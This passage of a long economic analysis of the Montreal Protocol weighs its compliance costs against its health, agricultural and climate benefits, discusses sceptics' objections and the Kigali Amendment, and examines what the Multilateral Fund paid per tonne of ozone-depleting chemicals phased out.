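| CFCs in sterilising gas | $1.43 | $1.3bn |
| CFCs in aerosols | –$0.88 | –$5.3bn |
| **Total** | | **$235.0bn** |

HCFCs have their own row because they also damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. Many firms therefore had to switch twice, first from CFCs to HCFCs and later to something else.

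Most of the quantities in this calculation are hypothetical. According to the study, the Protocol will have displaced 309 million ODP tonnes by 2050 (tonnes weighted by each chemical's power to destroy ozone relative to CFC-11), more than 200 times the world's consumption in 1986. The researchers also assumed that replacing a kilogram of these chemicals would cost as much in the 2050s as in the 1990s, although engineers would surely have found cheaper methods by then. Both assumptions raise the estimated cost. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, estimated the cost to the developed world at about $40 billion, a quarter of the $162 billion that the Canadian study assigns to the same countries.

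### Why the substitutes were cheaper than expected

Despite these high totals, Smith and colleagues concluded that the phase-out was costing much less than early forecasts had implied. One reason was that EPA's original model could include only the alternatives to CFCs that the forecasters knew about. It raised the price of CFCs step by step and estimated the price at which users would adopt each alternative. Electronics firms, for instance, had used CFC-113 to wash off the flux left by soldering. They then developed fluxes that needed no washing, and some firms ended up spending less than before.

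Switching to hydrocarbons cut the cost of aerosol propellant by up to 80%. Hydrocarbons burn, so manufacturers had to pay once for sprinklers, ventilation and separate storage, but they saved more than this on propellant. They had already learned how to make the change under the spray-can bans of the late 1970s, so some of the learning that kept the Protocol's costs down came from earlier national laws. Asthma inhalers were harder to change, and the study includes $2.5 billion for developing and testing new ones.

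Simple ways of using less also helped. Hospitals had sterilised instruments with a gas that was 88% CFC-12, and many cut their use of it by waiting until the steriliser was full. The obvious chemical substitute cost about $12 per kilogram, against $1.50 for CFC-12, but only about 15% of users needed it. A forecaster who assumed that the substitute would replace CFC-12 kilogram for kilogram would have greatly overestimated the cost.

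The treaty's design contributed to the savings. The Protocol limits the total quantity of each group of chemicals and lets governments decide how to meet the limit. Many governments gave industry the same freedom, so firms converted the uses that were cheap to convert first and had more time for the difficult ones. Firms and governments also shared what they learned through the treaty's technical panels. In *Global Environmental Policy*, an early assessment of the Protocol for Canada, Smith and Vodden (1989) expected market-oriented rules to direct the cuts to where they cost least.

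The same pattern appears in other regulations. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 rules, most of them American. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. Regulators underestimated the cost per unit about as often as they overestimated it, but they consistently overestimated it for rules that relied on economic incentives. The American phase-out, which used tradable CFC allowances and a tax, was one such rule.

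They traced many of the other errors to regulators' estimates of how much pollution a rule would remove, which were often too high. Overestimating this quantity inflates the estimated benefits as well as the costs. This is a particular risk for the Montreal Protocol because the quantity removed depends on the no-treaty scenario.

Some claims about low costs were also overstated. In Environment Canada's brochure, Stephen Andersen, an EPA official who co-chaired the Protocol's technology panel and advised the study, wrote that most consumers had not noticed any effect on prices. Americans with older cars probably did notice an effect. According to Lieberman, the retail price of CFC-12 for car air conditioners reached $40–50 a pound in the United States but stayed well below $10 in most of western Europe.

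### Fisheries, farming and materials

Smith and colleagues estimated damage to the world's fisheries and crops by dividing EPA's 1992 estimates for the United States by the American share of world production, rather than modeling it.

| | US benefit | US share of world production | World benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries | $14.3bn | 6% | $238bn |
| Farming | $34.4bn | 18% (cereals) | $191bn |
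| Materials | $7.5bn | 25% (PVC plastic) | $30bn |

This estimate assumes that ultraviolet radiation harms a dollar's worth of fish or grain equally everywhere. The largest benefit, to fisheries, also has the weakest support. By 1997, research on plankton, the base of the marine food chain, suggested much smaller effects than EPA had assumed. One study found that ozone loss had reduced yearly plankton production in the southern part of the Southern Ocean by only about 0.5%. The researchers who estimated the benefits acknowledged that their fisheries figure was therefore a maximum. Without fisheries, the benefits drop to $221 billion, slightly less than the costs.

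The evidence on crops was thin too. In a six-year experiment with soybeans, a sensitive variety lost up to 25% of its yield under radiation equivalent to a 25% loss of ozone, while a tolerant variety produced more than usual. Farmers would have had decades to change varieties, so the sensitive variety's loss overstates what farmers would have lost. The study values all three items together at $230 billion to $918 billion, and the low end is also just below the cost.

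Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% reduces the costs by two-thirds, from $394 billion to $126 billion, but the benefits by less than a third, from $570 billion to $406 billion. It would be more plausible for the benefits to fall by a larger share than the costs, because damage in the no-treaty scenario builds up slowly and is worst near the end of the period. The study probably places too much of the benefit in the early years. If so, $459 billion is too high even if EPA's original estimates were right.

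The claim that the Protocol pays for itself without counting health is therefore fragile. The case for it depends on the cancers and cataracts.

### Pricing the deaths

Smith and colleagues did not put a monetary value on illness or death because they knew of no accepted way to apply values from rich countries to poor ones. But their appendix lists estimates of the value of a statistical life from five reviews, ranging from $1.6 million to $10.1 million, so readers can easily attempt the calculation.

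At $5 million each, the 333,500 avoided deaths are worth $1.7 trillion. Adding this to the other benefits would raise the ratio of benefits to costs from 2 to 9, but the $1.7 trillion is undiscounted and the other benefits are discounted. Most of the deaths would have occurred late in the period, almost 40% of them in the 2050s. If they all fell in 2045, as a rough average, discounting them at 5% back to 1997 would divide their value by 10.4.

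| Value of a statistical life | Present value of deaths avoided | All benefits | Benefits ÷ costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths not priced | – | $459bn | 2.0 |
| $2 million | $64bn | $523bn | 2.2 |
| $5 million | $160bn | $619bn | 2.6 |
| $10 million | $321bn | $780bn | 3.3 |

Using a 3% discount rate makes little difference, because it raises the costs along with the value of the deaths avoided. At $5 million per death, the ratio is 2.5. It matters more whether the value of a statistical life grows with incomes, as economists often assume. If it starts at $5 million and grows by 2% a year until 2045, the ratio at a 5% discount rate is 3.7.

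Nonfatal illnesses add less to the benefits than one might expect from the number of cases, except possibly cataracts. EPA estimated that a basal cell cancer cost $5,900, a squamous cell cancer $10,400 and a melanoma $22,200. Assuming the same rough timing, all 20.6 million skin cancers add about $17 billion. An American study from 1987 found that people would pay $21,100 to avoid a cataract. At that value, cataracts would add $262 billion, more than the deaths do at $5 million each. By 1997, however, surgery cost about $1,000 per eye and patients recovered quickly. At $1,000 per case, cataracts add only $12 billion, though that is too low for places where people go blind waiting for an operation.

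None of these choices brings the ratio near the 100 or more in EPA's analyses. EPA's ratios are much higher because the agency counted health effects much further into the future and discounted them at 2%, which divides the value of a death in 2045 by 2.6 instead of 10.4. The higher ratios are therefore not evidence that the treaty was especially valuable to Americans.

### The sceptical case

Ben Lieberman, an analyst at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued in the 1990s that governments had exaggerated the benefits of the phase-out and played down its costs. In *The High Cost of Cool* (1994), he put the cost to the United States at $45–100 billion, or $445 to $994 per household. In 1998 he extended the argument to the whole treaty and concluded that its benefits could well be negligible.

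His argument about costs is the less important of the two. His range for the United States overlaps with EPA's $40–60 billion, and his suggestion that the global bill might exceed $100 billion is well below the $235 billion in the Canadian study, which he cites. Part of the price that American drivers paid for CFC-12 was a tax of more than $5 a pound. They had good reason to resent it, but the Canadian study's definition makes it a transfer to the government, not a cost to society. His argument about the speed of the phase-out was stronger. Americans and others owned about $132 billion worth of equipment that needed CFCs, and a slower schedule would have let more of it wear out before CFCs were phased out.

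The main disagreement is about benefits. Lieberman pointed out that most measurements over populated areas showed no long-term rise in ultraviolet-B, the part of sunlight that ozone filters out. Researchers who looked for damage to eyes and skin in Punta Arenas, a Chilean city near the Antarctic ozone hole, had found none. He calculated that even a 10% increase in radiation would raise a person's exposure only as much as moving 60 miles closer to the equator.

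Lieberman was right that some politicians and journalists had described harm that was not happening. Al Gore, for example, had repeated a story about blind rabbits in Patagonia that even Greenpeace later disowned. But conditions in 1998 are poor evidence about the treaty's benefits, because CFC production had fallen by about 80% by then, and EPA's model also projects little extra illness with the treaty in force. The benefits depend on how much radiation people would have faced if emissions had kept growing. In the "world avoided" simulation of 2009, radiation more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes by 2060 and was still rising. By Lieberman's rule of thumb, that doubling is like moving 600 miles.

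Lieberman asked how decades of unrestricted use could have done no visible harm if a few more years would have been so dangerous. The danger grows because CFCs stay in the air for decades, so their concentration keeps climbing, and in the simulations ozone losses eventually stop being gradual. His view that governments could safely have waited several years is harder to dismiss. A delay of three or four years would presumably have caused far fewer deaths than the 70,000 to 198,000 estimated in the Canadian study for a twenty-year delay.

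He cited research from 1993 that attributed melanoma to wavelengths the ozone layer does not block. If that were correct, the Canadian study's estimate of avoided deaths would fall by about two-thirds, to 105,000. EPA still includes melanoma, but it has to use another cancer's wavelength weights, so this part of the estimate remains less certain than the rest.

Lieberman's doubts about compliance proved partly justified. CFC production rose by 304% in China and 889% in India between 1986 and 1995, and he thought it unclear whether the growth in developing countries would soon reverse. Developing countries did phase out CFCs once their ten-year grace period ended, but illegal CFC-11 emissions from eastern China later showed that his worry about enforcement was reasonable. He also feared that more expensive equipment would keep refrigeration and air conditioning from the poor. Both have since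 spread rapidly in China and India, though they might have spread faster with CFCs.

His best prediction was that governments might later restrict the substitute HFCs because they warm the climate, which would force industry to pay for another change of chemicals. The parties agreed to restrict HFCs in Kigali in 2016. The Canadian study assumes that HFCs will replace most HCFCs, but its $235 billion cost estimate includes nothing for replacing the HFCs, and its $459 billion benefit estimate includes nothing for the warming that the Protocol has prevented.

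## The climate benefit the Montreal Protocol was not designed for

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, but most of the chemicals it restricts also warm the climate. Reduced warming is therefore a co-benefit of the treaty. It is probably worth more than all the damage to fisheries, farming and materials in the Canadian study of 1997, and many times more on some assumptions.

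### Converting CFCs into carbon dioxide

The Earth gives off infrared radiation, and greenhouse gases absorb part of it on its way to space. CFCs absorb it at wavelengths that carbon dioxide and water vapour mostly let through, so small amounts have a large effect. CFCs also stay in the air for decades. Analysts compare gases by their global warming potential (GWP), the warming effect of a kilogram of a gas over a set period, usually 100 years, relative to that of a kilogram of carbon dioxide. *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders, Andersen and colleagues, 2007) uses GWPs from 5 for methyl bromide to 11,000 for CFC-12.

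Suppose an old car air conditioner leaks one kilogram of CFC-12:

1 kg × 11,000 = 11,000 kg, or 11 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e)

Emissions of ozone-depleting substances peaked in 1988 at 9.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The world emitted about 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide itself that year.

### Emissions avoided by 2010

Velders and colleagues compared emissions under the Protocol with a no-treaty scenario in which emissions grew by 2–3% a year from 1987. They chose this rate because refrigeration, solvents and foams were mature markets that tended to grow about as fast as the economy. By 2010, emissions in the no-treaty scenario reached 15–18 Gt CO2e a year, compared with 1.4 Gt under the treaty. The researchers then subtracted two offsets. Losing ozone would have cooled the climate somewhat, because ozone is itself a greenhouse gas, and some CFC substitutes also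 cause warming.

| In 2010 | Emissions, Gt CO2e a year | Radiative forcing, watts per m² |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided by the Protocol | 13.3–16.7 | 0.28–0.33 |
| Offset for ozone loss | –2.7 to –3.3 | –0.06 |
| Offset for HFC substitutes | –0.9 | –0.02 |
| **Net effect** | **9.7–12.5** | **0.20–0.25** |

(Radiative forcing is the change in the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it gives off.)

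The researchers compared this with the Kyoto Protocol, whose first targets required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of 5.8% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Those countries' emissions would otherwise have risen by about 6%, so meeting the targets meant a reduction of about 2 Gt a year. The net effect of the Montreal Protocol was five to six times as large. Kyoto's targets were only meant as a first step, so the difference reflects the potency of CFCs more than the relative quality of the treaties' designs.

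The result depends less on assumed growth than the health estimates do, because it extends only to 2010. If emissions had stayed at their 1990 level, the reduction by 2010 would have been about 8 Gt, or 5.6 Gt after offsets of 30%, which is still almost three times the Kyoto target.

Velders and colleagues also modelled a world in which chemists had not warned about CFCs in 1974. After that warning, North American consumers gave up CFC sprays and several governments restricted them, so world CFC production fell from about 910,000 tonnes in 1974 to 850,000 in 1979, before climbing to 1.17 million by 1987. Without the warning, emissions in 2010 might have reached 24–76 Gt CO2e. IGSD claims that the phase-outs have delayed warming by up to 45 years, but that figure comes from the scenario without the warning and assumes growth of 7% a year. For the Protocol alone, Velders and colleagues estimated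 a delay of 7 to 12 years, measured as the time carbon dioxide would take to add the same forcing.

They also pointed out that without the Montreal Protocol, governments would almost certainly have put CFCs into the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect in 2005. Some of the reduction attributed to the Montreal Protocol would then have come anyway, though later, at higher cost, and with no limits on developing countries.

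### How much warming the chemicals have caused

The warming that CFCs have already caused can be used to check these numbers. *Large Contribution of Ozone-Depleting Substances to Global and Arctic Warming* (Sigmond, Polvani and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 runs of a Canadian climate model using recorded emissions with 20 runs that held ozone-depleting substances at their 1955 levels. By 2001–2005, global temperature was 0.38°C higher in the runs with recorded emissions. A similar experiment with carbon dioxide gave a difference of 0.63°C. Ozone-depleting substances caused 30% of the human-made warming of the period, before subtracting the cooling from air pollution particles.

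The model may overstate the warming somewhat. In the model, these chemicals have a forcing of 0.48 watts per square metre between 1955 and 2005, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC) best estimate is 0.36. Scaling the warming down in proportion gives about 0.29°C.

The Protocol came too late to prevent most of this damage. In the Canadian model, each watt per square metre of forcing from these chemicals produced about 0.8°C of warming. At that ratio, the 0.28–0.33 watts per square metre that the treaty did avoid by 2010 correspond to roughly a quarter of a degree.

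Estimates for later dates are larger and depend more on the no-treaty scenario. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* (Bernhard, Bais and colleagues, 2023), an assessment for the Protocol's panel on environmental effects, summarises a simulation in which the treaty avoids about 1°C of global warming by 2050. The 2022 international ozone assessment gave 0.5–1°C by mid-century, compared with a scenario it described as extreme.

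### Carbon in plants and soils

The largest estimates of the Protocol's climate benefit also count its protection of plants, which absorb less carbon dioxide when ultraviolet radiation slows their growth. Young, Harper and colleagues (2021) were the first to model this effect for a world without the Protocol. In their scenario, CFCs grew by 3% a year, which destroyed about 72% of the ozone layer by 2100 and raised plant-damaging radiation to 4.5 times its earlier level. They assumed, based on field experiments, that plants take up 3% less carbon for every 10% increase in this radiation.

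By the last two decades of the century, plants and soils held 580 Gt less carbon than under the treaty, with a range of 325–690 Gt. This added 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and 0.85°C (0.5–1.0°C) to global temperature. The CFCs themselves added another 1.7°C, for a total of about 2.5°C. (IGSD's fact sheet gives the range as 325–690 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, but these are tonnes of carbon. Each makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the fact sheet understates the result.)

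The low end of the range comes from a test in which plants were only a tenth as sensitive to the radiation, an effect probably too small for a field experiment to detect. The loss is still large because small yearly reductions add up over decades while the radiation keeps rising.

Bernhard and colleagues advise caution about these numbers because nobody has established that the 3% rule holds at such high doses, species differ greatly, and plants can make compounds that block ultraviolet light. But stronger ultraviolet radiation would also break down more dead plant matter, releasing extra carbon dioxide. A companion assessment, *Interactive effects of changes in UV radiation and climate on terrestrial ecosystems*, concludes that radiation in a world without the Protocol would probably have exceeded what most species can tolerate. A collapse of the ozone layer could therefore plausibly have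 caused a large loss of carbon.

The 0.85°C estimate assumes that governments would not have curbed ozone-depleting emissions without the Protocol. Most of the effect appears after 2040, and Young and colleagues themselves think that damage to crops would have pushed governments to act, making their projections for 2100 unlikely even without the 1987 treaty. The estimate should therefore count for very little in a valuation of the Protocol. The 2.5°C total, which IGSD presents as warming the Protocol is on course to avoid, has the same weakness.

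### The cooling effect of ozone loss

Scientists disagree widely about how much ozone loss cools the climate. Velders and colleagues assumed that this cooling cancels about 20% of the warming from the chemicals that destroy ozone. Among the later studies that Bernhard and colleagues review, four found a very large effect, which cancelled up to 80% of the warming in some of them. Several others found a small effect, which cancelled around 25% or less, and in Sigmond and colleagues' model it was negligible.

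Chiodo and Polvani argue that the four studies with high estimates have flaws, such as a short period of data or unrealistically severe ozone loss. Their argument seems a good reason to favour the lower figures, although Polvani also co-authored the Canadian model study. Bernhard and colleagues concluded that the high and low estimates cannot yet be reconciled, and the IPCC declined to give a number in its latest report.

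If the offset in the table above were 80% instead of 20%, the net emissions avoided in 2010 would fall from about 11 Gt to about 2 Gt, roughly the same as the Kyoto target.

### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

The other offset comes from HFCs. It was small in 2010, partly because firms had replaced, without turning to other fluorocarbons, about 80% of the CFCs and similar chemicals they would otherwise have used. But HFC use was growing by 10–15% a year by 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), because of the phase-out of older chemicals and rising demand for air conditioning and refrigeration. The Secretariat projects that, without new limits, emissions would have risen from 1.45 Gt CO2e in 2020 to 4.26 Gt in 2050.

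The Kigali Amendment requires countries to cut HFC production and consumption by 80–85% from their baselines. Rich countries began in 2019 and must finish by 2036. Most developing countries started in 2024 and have until 2045, while a smaller group, including India, starts in 2028 and has until 2047. The Secretariat expects the schedule to prevent more than 80 Gt CO2e of emissions by 2050 and 0.1°C of warming by mid-century.

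The estimate that the Kigali Amendment will avoid "up to 0.5°C" of warming by 2100 is at the top of the usual range. Bernhard and colleagues report that HFCs would have added 0.28–0.44°C by then without the amendment and will add about 0.04°C with it, so the amendment avoids 0.24–0.40°C. Officials also speak of avoiding up to 1°C, but that figure includes the effect of more efficient cooling equipment, and the amendment does not regulate efficiency. Some of the reduction in HFCs would have happened anyway. The European Union, for example, had decided ten years before Kigali to remove the most potent refrigerants from car air conditioners.

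By mid-November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment (allAfrica, *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*, 2026). World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties have met their first targets. Those targets may have been easy to meet. According to the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily (2026), China's cumulative HFC production has been 1.185 Gt CO2e below its limits, and its cumulative consumption 0.759 Gt CO2e below. Either China has cut much further than the treaty requires, or the early limits have not yet restrained it.

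Much of the warming that Kigali prevents would have come from substitutes for the chemicals that the Protocol had banned. If an analyst has already subtracted that warming from the Protocol's benefit, Kigali restores part of what was subtracted. Otherwise, adding Kigali's 0.24–0.40°C as a new gain overstates what the whole treaty has achieved.

### The value of the avoided emissions

Economists value the avoided emissions using the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. The Multilateral Fund, which pays for the Protocol's projects in developing countries, uses $40 a tonne. IGSD prefers $185, the central estimate of a 2022 study by Rennert and colleagues that gave a range of $44 to $413. At these prices, the kilogram of CFC-12 in the car air conditioner would do $440 or about $2,000 of damage. The Canadian study put the average extra cost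 of replacing a kilogram of CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning at $4.62.

IGSD reports savings to society of $2 trillion to $9.5 trillion. The range is 51.1 Gt CO2e multiplied by the two prices, and it covers only the emissions that developing countries avoided between 1995 and 2021.

The table below gives a rough estimate for the whole world, based on Velders and colleagues' results. It assumes that net avoided emissions rose in a straight line from zero in 1988 to their 2010 level, and it counts none after 2010. To match the Canadian study, it treats both carbon prices as 2020 dollars, converts them to 1997 dollars and discounts the benefits to 1997 at 5%. The last two columns add the result to that study's $459 billion of other benefits, still leaving out health, and divide the total by its $235 billion of costs.

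| Assumption | Net emissions avoided in 2010 | Value at $40 | Value at $185 | Benefits ÷ costs at $40 | Benefits ÷ costs at $185 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate ignored | – | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Emissions grow 2–3% a year, 20% ozone offset | 11.1 Gt | $2.4tn | $11.3tn | 12 | 50 |
| Emissions stay at their 1990 level, 30% total offset | 5.6 Gt | $1.2tn | $5.7tn | 7 | 26 |
| Emissions grow 2–3% a year, 80% ozone offset | 2.1 Gt | $0.5tn | $2.1tn | 4 | 11 |

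The $185 columns are too high for a comparison with the Canadian study because Rennert and colleagues used a discount rate of about 2%, and a rate of 5% would have given a much lower price. The $40 columns are a better guide, and even there the climate benefit is at least as large as the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials combined. Without health benefits, the Protocol's economic case looked fragile because it depended on a doubtful estimate of the benefit to fisheries. With climate included, the benefits exceed the costs even if the fisheries benefit is zero.

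These emissions would have caused damage over a long period, but the estimate depends on only about two decades of assumed emissions growth, far fewer than the cancer totals depend on.

### Whether to expect co-benefits in advance

Scientists had anticipated the climate benefit before 1987, so it is weak support for the view that an evaluator that year should have added something to the Protocol's benefits for gains nobody had thought of yet. Veerabhadran Ramanathan published a paper on the greenhouse effect of CFCs in 1975, and Bernhard and colleagues note that people anticipated the climate effects when governments were setting up the Protocol. Leaving out reduced warming was an ordinary omission, because an evaluator could have listed it as a known benefit and given a range for it in tonnes, even without a price. The effect on plants and soils is a better example of a surprise, since Young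 and colleagues still described the link as unexplored in 2021, but it is also the least certain of the estimates.

An assessment that counts the Protocol's unplanned climate benefit should also count its unplanned harms, such as the growth of HFCs. Another is HFC-23, which factories produce unintentionally when they make the CFC substitute HCFC-22. According to IGSD, HFC-23 accounted for about 15% of the forcing from all HFCs around 2020. In November 2026 the parties asked for further scientific analysis of the gap between reported and detected emissions, according to the Ozone Secretariat. These harms are much smaller than the climate benefit, unless the highest estimates of the ozone offset are right. Nobody could have been sure of that in 1987, because firms might have replaced most CFCs with other fluorocarbons.

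The Protocol is also a biased example, since people study and celebrate it partly because it turned out well. Suppose that 20 treaties each have one large side effect, worth either plus or minus $100 billion with equal odds, so the expected value is zero. If ten turn out well and historians write mainly about those, readers will conclude that treaties usually bring an extra $100 billion. Zaelke and Osho (2026) point out in *Climate action whose time is here*, however, that the disasters a successful treaty prevents never become news, so some good treaties may stay obscure. This makes fame a less reliable sign of success, but it doesn't make the famous treaties typical.

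A better argument for expecting some extra benefit from this treaty rests on how long CFCs last. They were new to the atmosphere and accumulated there because they break down so slowly. That persistence allowed them to reach the ozone layer, helped make them powerful greenhouse gases, and would have prolonged any other harm they caused. Cutting emissions of such a chemical reduces all of its effects, including those nobody has discovered. But the argument applies equally to long-lived substitutes, which include some HFCs. An evaluator in 1987 could reasonably have raised the estimated benefit slightly and widened the range on both sides, but had no basis for adding the trillions of dollars that the climate benefit now appears to be worth.

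## What the Multilateral Fund paid for each tonne removed

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Both expected demand for refrigerators to grow quickly, and neither wanted to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' incremental costs of compliance. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The Protocol's ban on trade in CFCs with non-members also pushed countries to join, so their membership can't be attributed to the Fund alone.

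The Fund's accounts record actual payments, whereas the estimates of global compliance costs multiply assumed prices by hypothetical quantities. The accounts show what donors paid for each tonne removed, but not how many of those tonnes would have been removed anyway.

### Who pays and who decides

Developed countries contribute based on the scale that sets their United Nations dues, and no country pays more than 22% of the total, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a group of experts that advises the parties. The parties set a new budget every three years.

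An Executive Committee approves the projects. In 2025 it had seven members from developing countries, including China, and seven from developed countries, including the United States. If the members can't reach consensus, a decision needs a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other. The World Bank and three UN agencies (UNDP, UNEP and UNIDO) prepare most projects with governments and supervise them. By mid-2025 the committee had approved $4.28 billion, including $450 million for the agencies' own costs, according to the Multilateral Fund (2025).

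### Paying for one factory

The Fund pays for new equipment, training, patents and, up to a limit, higher running costs. When a chemical plant closes, the Fund can also cover lost profits and compensate workers. The committee sets cost-effectiveness thresholds, which cap the payment per kilogram of chemical a factory stops using. It agreed the current caps for HFCs in December 2024, after seven years of discussion.

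| Factory product | Maximum payment per kg | Maximum for running costs, within that total |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic refrigerators | $13.76 | $5.75 |
| Commercial refrigeration | $16.50 | $5.50 |
| Home air conditioners | $13.60 | $7.60 |
| Commercial air conditioners | $15.00 | $7.90 |
| Polyurethane foam | $9.00 | $5.20 |

Suppose a factory uses 40 tonnes of HFCs a year in shop refrigerators and wants to switch to propane. Because propane burns, the firm needs $500,000 worth of new filling machines, gas detectors and ventilation. Suitable parts also raise its running costs by $7 for each kilogram of HFC replaced, but the Fund accepts only $5.50 of this:

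eligible cost = $500,000 + 40,000 kg × $5.50 = $720,000

maximum payment = 40,000 kg × $16.50 = $660,000

The Fund pays $660,000 of the conversion's $780,000 cost, and the firm pays the other $120,000. If a company from a rich country owned a quarter of the factory, the payment would fall by a quarter, to $495,000. Small firms can get more per kilogram, because a gas detector costs about the same in a small workshop as in a large factory.

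Factories often convert for less than the maximum funding threshold. In earlier projects to replace HCFCs, commercial refrigeration firms outside China received an average of $10.96 per kilogram, compared with a threshold of $15.21. TEAP estimated that countries with unfinished phase-outs would need another $373 million at past prices or $508 million at the thresholds. Budgets based on the thresholds can therefore be more than a third too high.

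Paying for equipment doesn't guarantee that a firm will use it as planned. The Fund paid for Petra Engineering, a factory in Jordan, to switch its large rooftop air conditioners from HFCs to propane. In December 2024 the Fund's committee invited a proposal to use the equipment for propane chillers instead, with no extra money, which suggests that the original plan had run into trouble.

### The average price, and what it leaves out

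The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that donors had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025 and that the Fund had approved $4.49 billion. It reports a phase-out of 510,094 ODP tonnes, so the approved funding comes to about $8,800 per ODP tonne, or $8.80 per kilogram.

That average is too low because the total adds cuts in production to cuts in consumption. If a country closes a plant that made a tonne of CFCs a year and converts the factory that bought that tonne, the Fund counts two tonnes. By mid-2025 the total consisted of 293,228 tonnes of consumption and 205,377 of production. Dividing all the money by the consumption tonnes alone gives about $14,600 per ODP tonne. These are tonnes of annual use, so a lasting conversion prevents the same amount every year.

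The average also conceals large differences between types of project.

| Projects approved by mid-2025 | Money approved | ODP tonnes phased out | Cost per ODP kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halons (use and production) | $91m | 88,517 | $1.03 |
| Process agents (used inside chemical plants) | $130m | 71,735 | $1.82 |
| Aerosols | $93m | 27,606 | $3.37 |
| Closing production plants | $520m | 100,269 | $5.19 |
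| Foams | $445m | 69,790 | $6.37 |
| Refrigeration | $613m | 51,684 | $11.87 |
| Solvents | $109m | 7,320 | $14.86 |
| Fumigants | $136m | 8,451 | $16.15 |
| National phase-out plans | $1,358m | 70,386 | $19.29 |

Halons look very cheap to remove partly because a kilogram of halon destroys three to ten times as much ozone as a kilogram of CFC-11. The national plans cover many of the later and smaller uses, including those in repair workshops.

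The cost also varied by region. The Fund spent about $6.40 per ODP kilogram in Asia and the Pacific, where China's large factories bring down the average, and about $20 in Africa. A country that uses just under 15 tonnes of HFCs a year to service equipment can receive $135,000 to cut that by 10%, or about $90 per kilogram, while countries that use more get at most $5.10 per kilogram for the same kind of work. The higher payments help secure near-universal membership, which makes it harder for banned chemicals to move through countries without controls.

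The Fund's reviews do little to show whether its payments caused the reductions. The committee compares tonnes eliminated with tonnes planned (498,605 against 488,766 by mid-2025) and scores agencies against their own business plans. Neither comparison includes an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty. In a 2012 independent evaluation for the parties, the consultancy ICF judged the Fund efficient and effective. But the committee did not ask until May 2025 for options for tracking whether anyone carries out evaluators' recommendations.

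### Why the later tonnes cost more

The price of removing an ODP tonne has risen steeply, mainly because the Fund moved on to chemicals that do less damage to ozone, while the price of replacing a kilogram of chemical has hardly changed.

| | Per kg of chemical | Per ODP kg | Per tonne of CO2e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration projects, treated as all CFC-12 | $11.87 | $11.87 | $1.09 |
| HCFC-22 in room air conditioners, outside China | $10.05 | $183 | $5.55 |
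| HFC plans approved by mid-2025 | $7.55 | – | $4.00 |

HCFC-22 has 5.5% of the ozone-destroying power of CFC-11, so dividing $10.05 by 0.055 gives $183. None of these prices is adjusted for inflation, so the newer conversions are even cheaper in real terms.

The price per tonne of HFCs removed will probably rise. By October 2026 the committee had approved first-stage plans for 91 countries at a cost of $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat. These plans mostly aim for a 10% cut, and much of the work is training technicians and stopping leaks. Deeper cuts will require more factory conversions, for which the usual thresholds run from $9 to $16.50 per kilogram.

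The Multilateral Fund claims a much lower climate cost of 7 cents per tonne of CO2 equivalent, calculated by dividing about $3.6 billion by all 51.1 billion tonnes that developing countries avoided by 2021. That credits the Fund with reductions at factories it never paid for, including foreign-owned ones. On the same page, the Fund equates the chemicals phased out to 2.2 billion tonnes, apparently counting only one year's use, which would make the cost about $1.60 per tonne. Both figures are far below the $40 per tonne that the Fund uses as the social cost of carbon, so the climate benefit would justify the spending even if most of the reductions would have happened anyway.

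These prices cover only the donors' share of the cost. The 1997 Canadian study estimated that compliance would cost developing countries about $73 billion up to 2060. That estimate is probably too high, but firms and consumers clearly bore a large part of the cost.

### The budgets for 2024–2026 and 2027–2029

The parties set a record budget of $965 million for 2024–2026, up from $540 million in the previous three years. Most of the increase was unspent money from earlier periods, and new contributions rose only from $475 million to $525.6 million.

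In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new and $335 million is carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat. New contributions haven't been this low since the Fund's first three years. TEAP's latest estimate of the need, reported by allAfrica, was $1.23–1.69 billion, so the parties agreed on 41–57% of that amount.

The Secretariat calls the new budget adequate, and the gap doesn't prove it wrong. TEAP assumed that all 19 developing countries that had not ratified the Kigali Amendment by April 2026 would ratify it by 2029. It also calculated the cost of cuts from official baselines, which can be well above countries' actual use.

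### Changes that firms might have made anyway

Aerosols are the clearest case in which donors may have paid for profitable conversions. The Canadian study found that firms in developed countries saved an average of 88 cents for each kilogram of CFC propellant they replaced. The Fund nevertheless approved $93 million for aerosol projects, or $3.37 per kilogram. Some recipients probably couldn't have borrowed the money for fire-safety equipment, and the grants may have brought their conversions forward by years. Others would have switched once they saw competitors' costs fall.

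The rules for HFCs show how hard it is to exclude such firms. A firm that paid for its own switch from CFCs or HCFCs to HFCs can now claim money from the Fund for its next conversion. Without this rule, the Fund would punish firms that acted early and encourage others to wait for a grant. But the rule also covers firms that switched to powerful HFCs as late as 2024, eight years after governments agreed to cut them.

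Paying firms to close or convert factories can also encourage them to build new ones. The Fund therefore excludes HFC capacity installed after 1 January 2020 in most developing countries and after 1 January 2024 in the group that includes India. Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, so firms still had about three years in the first group and seven in the second to add capacity that would qualify.

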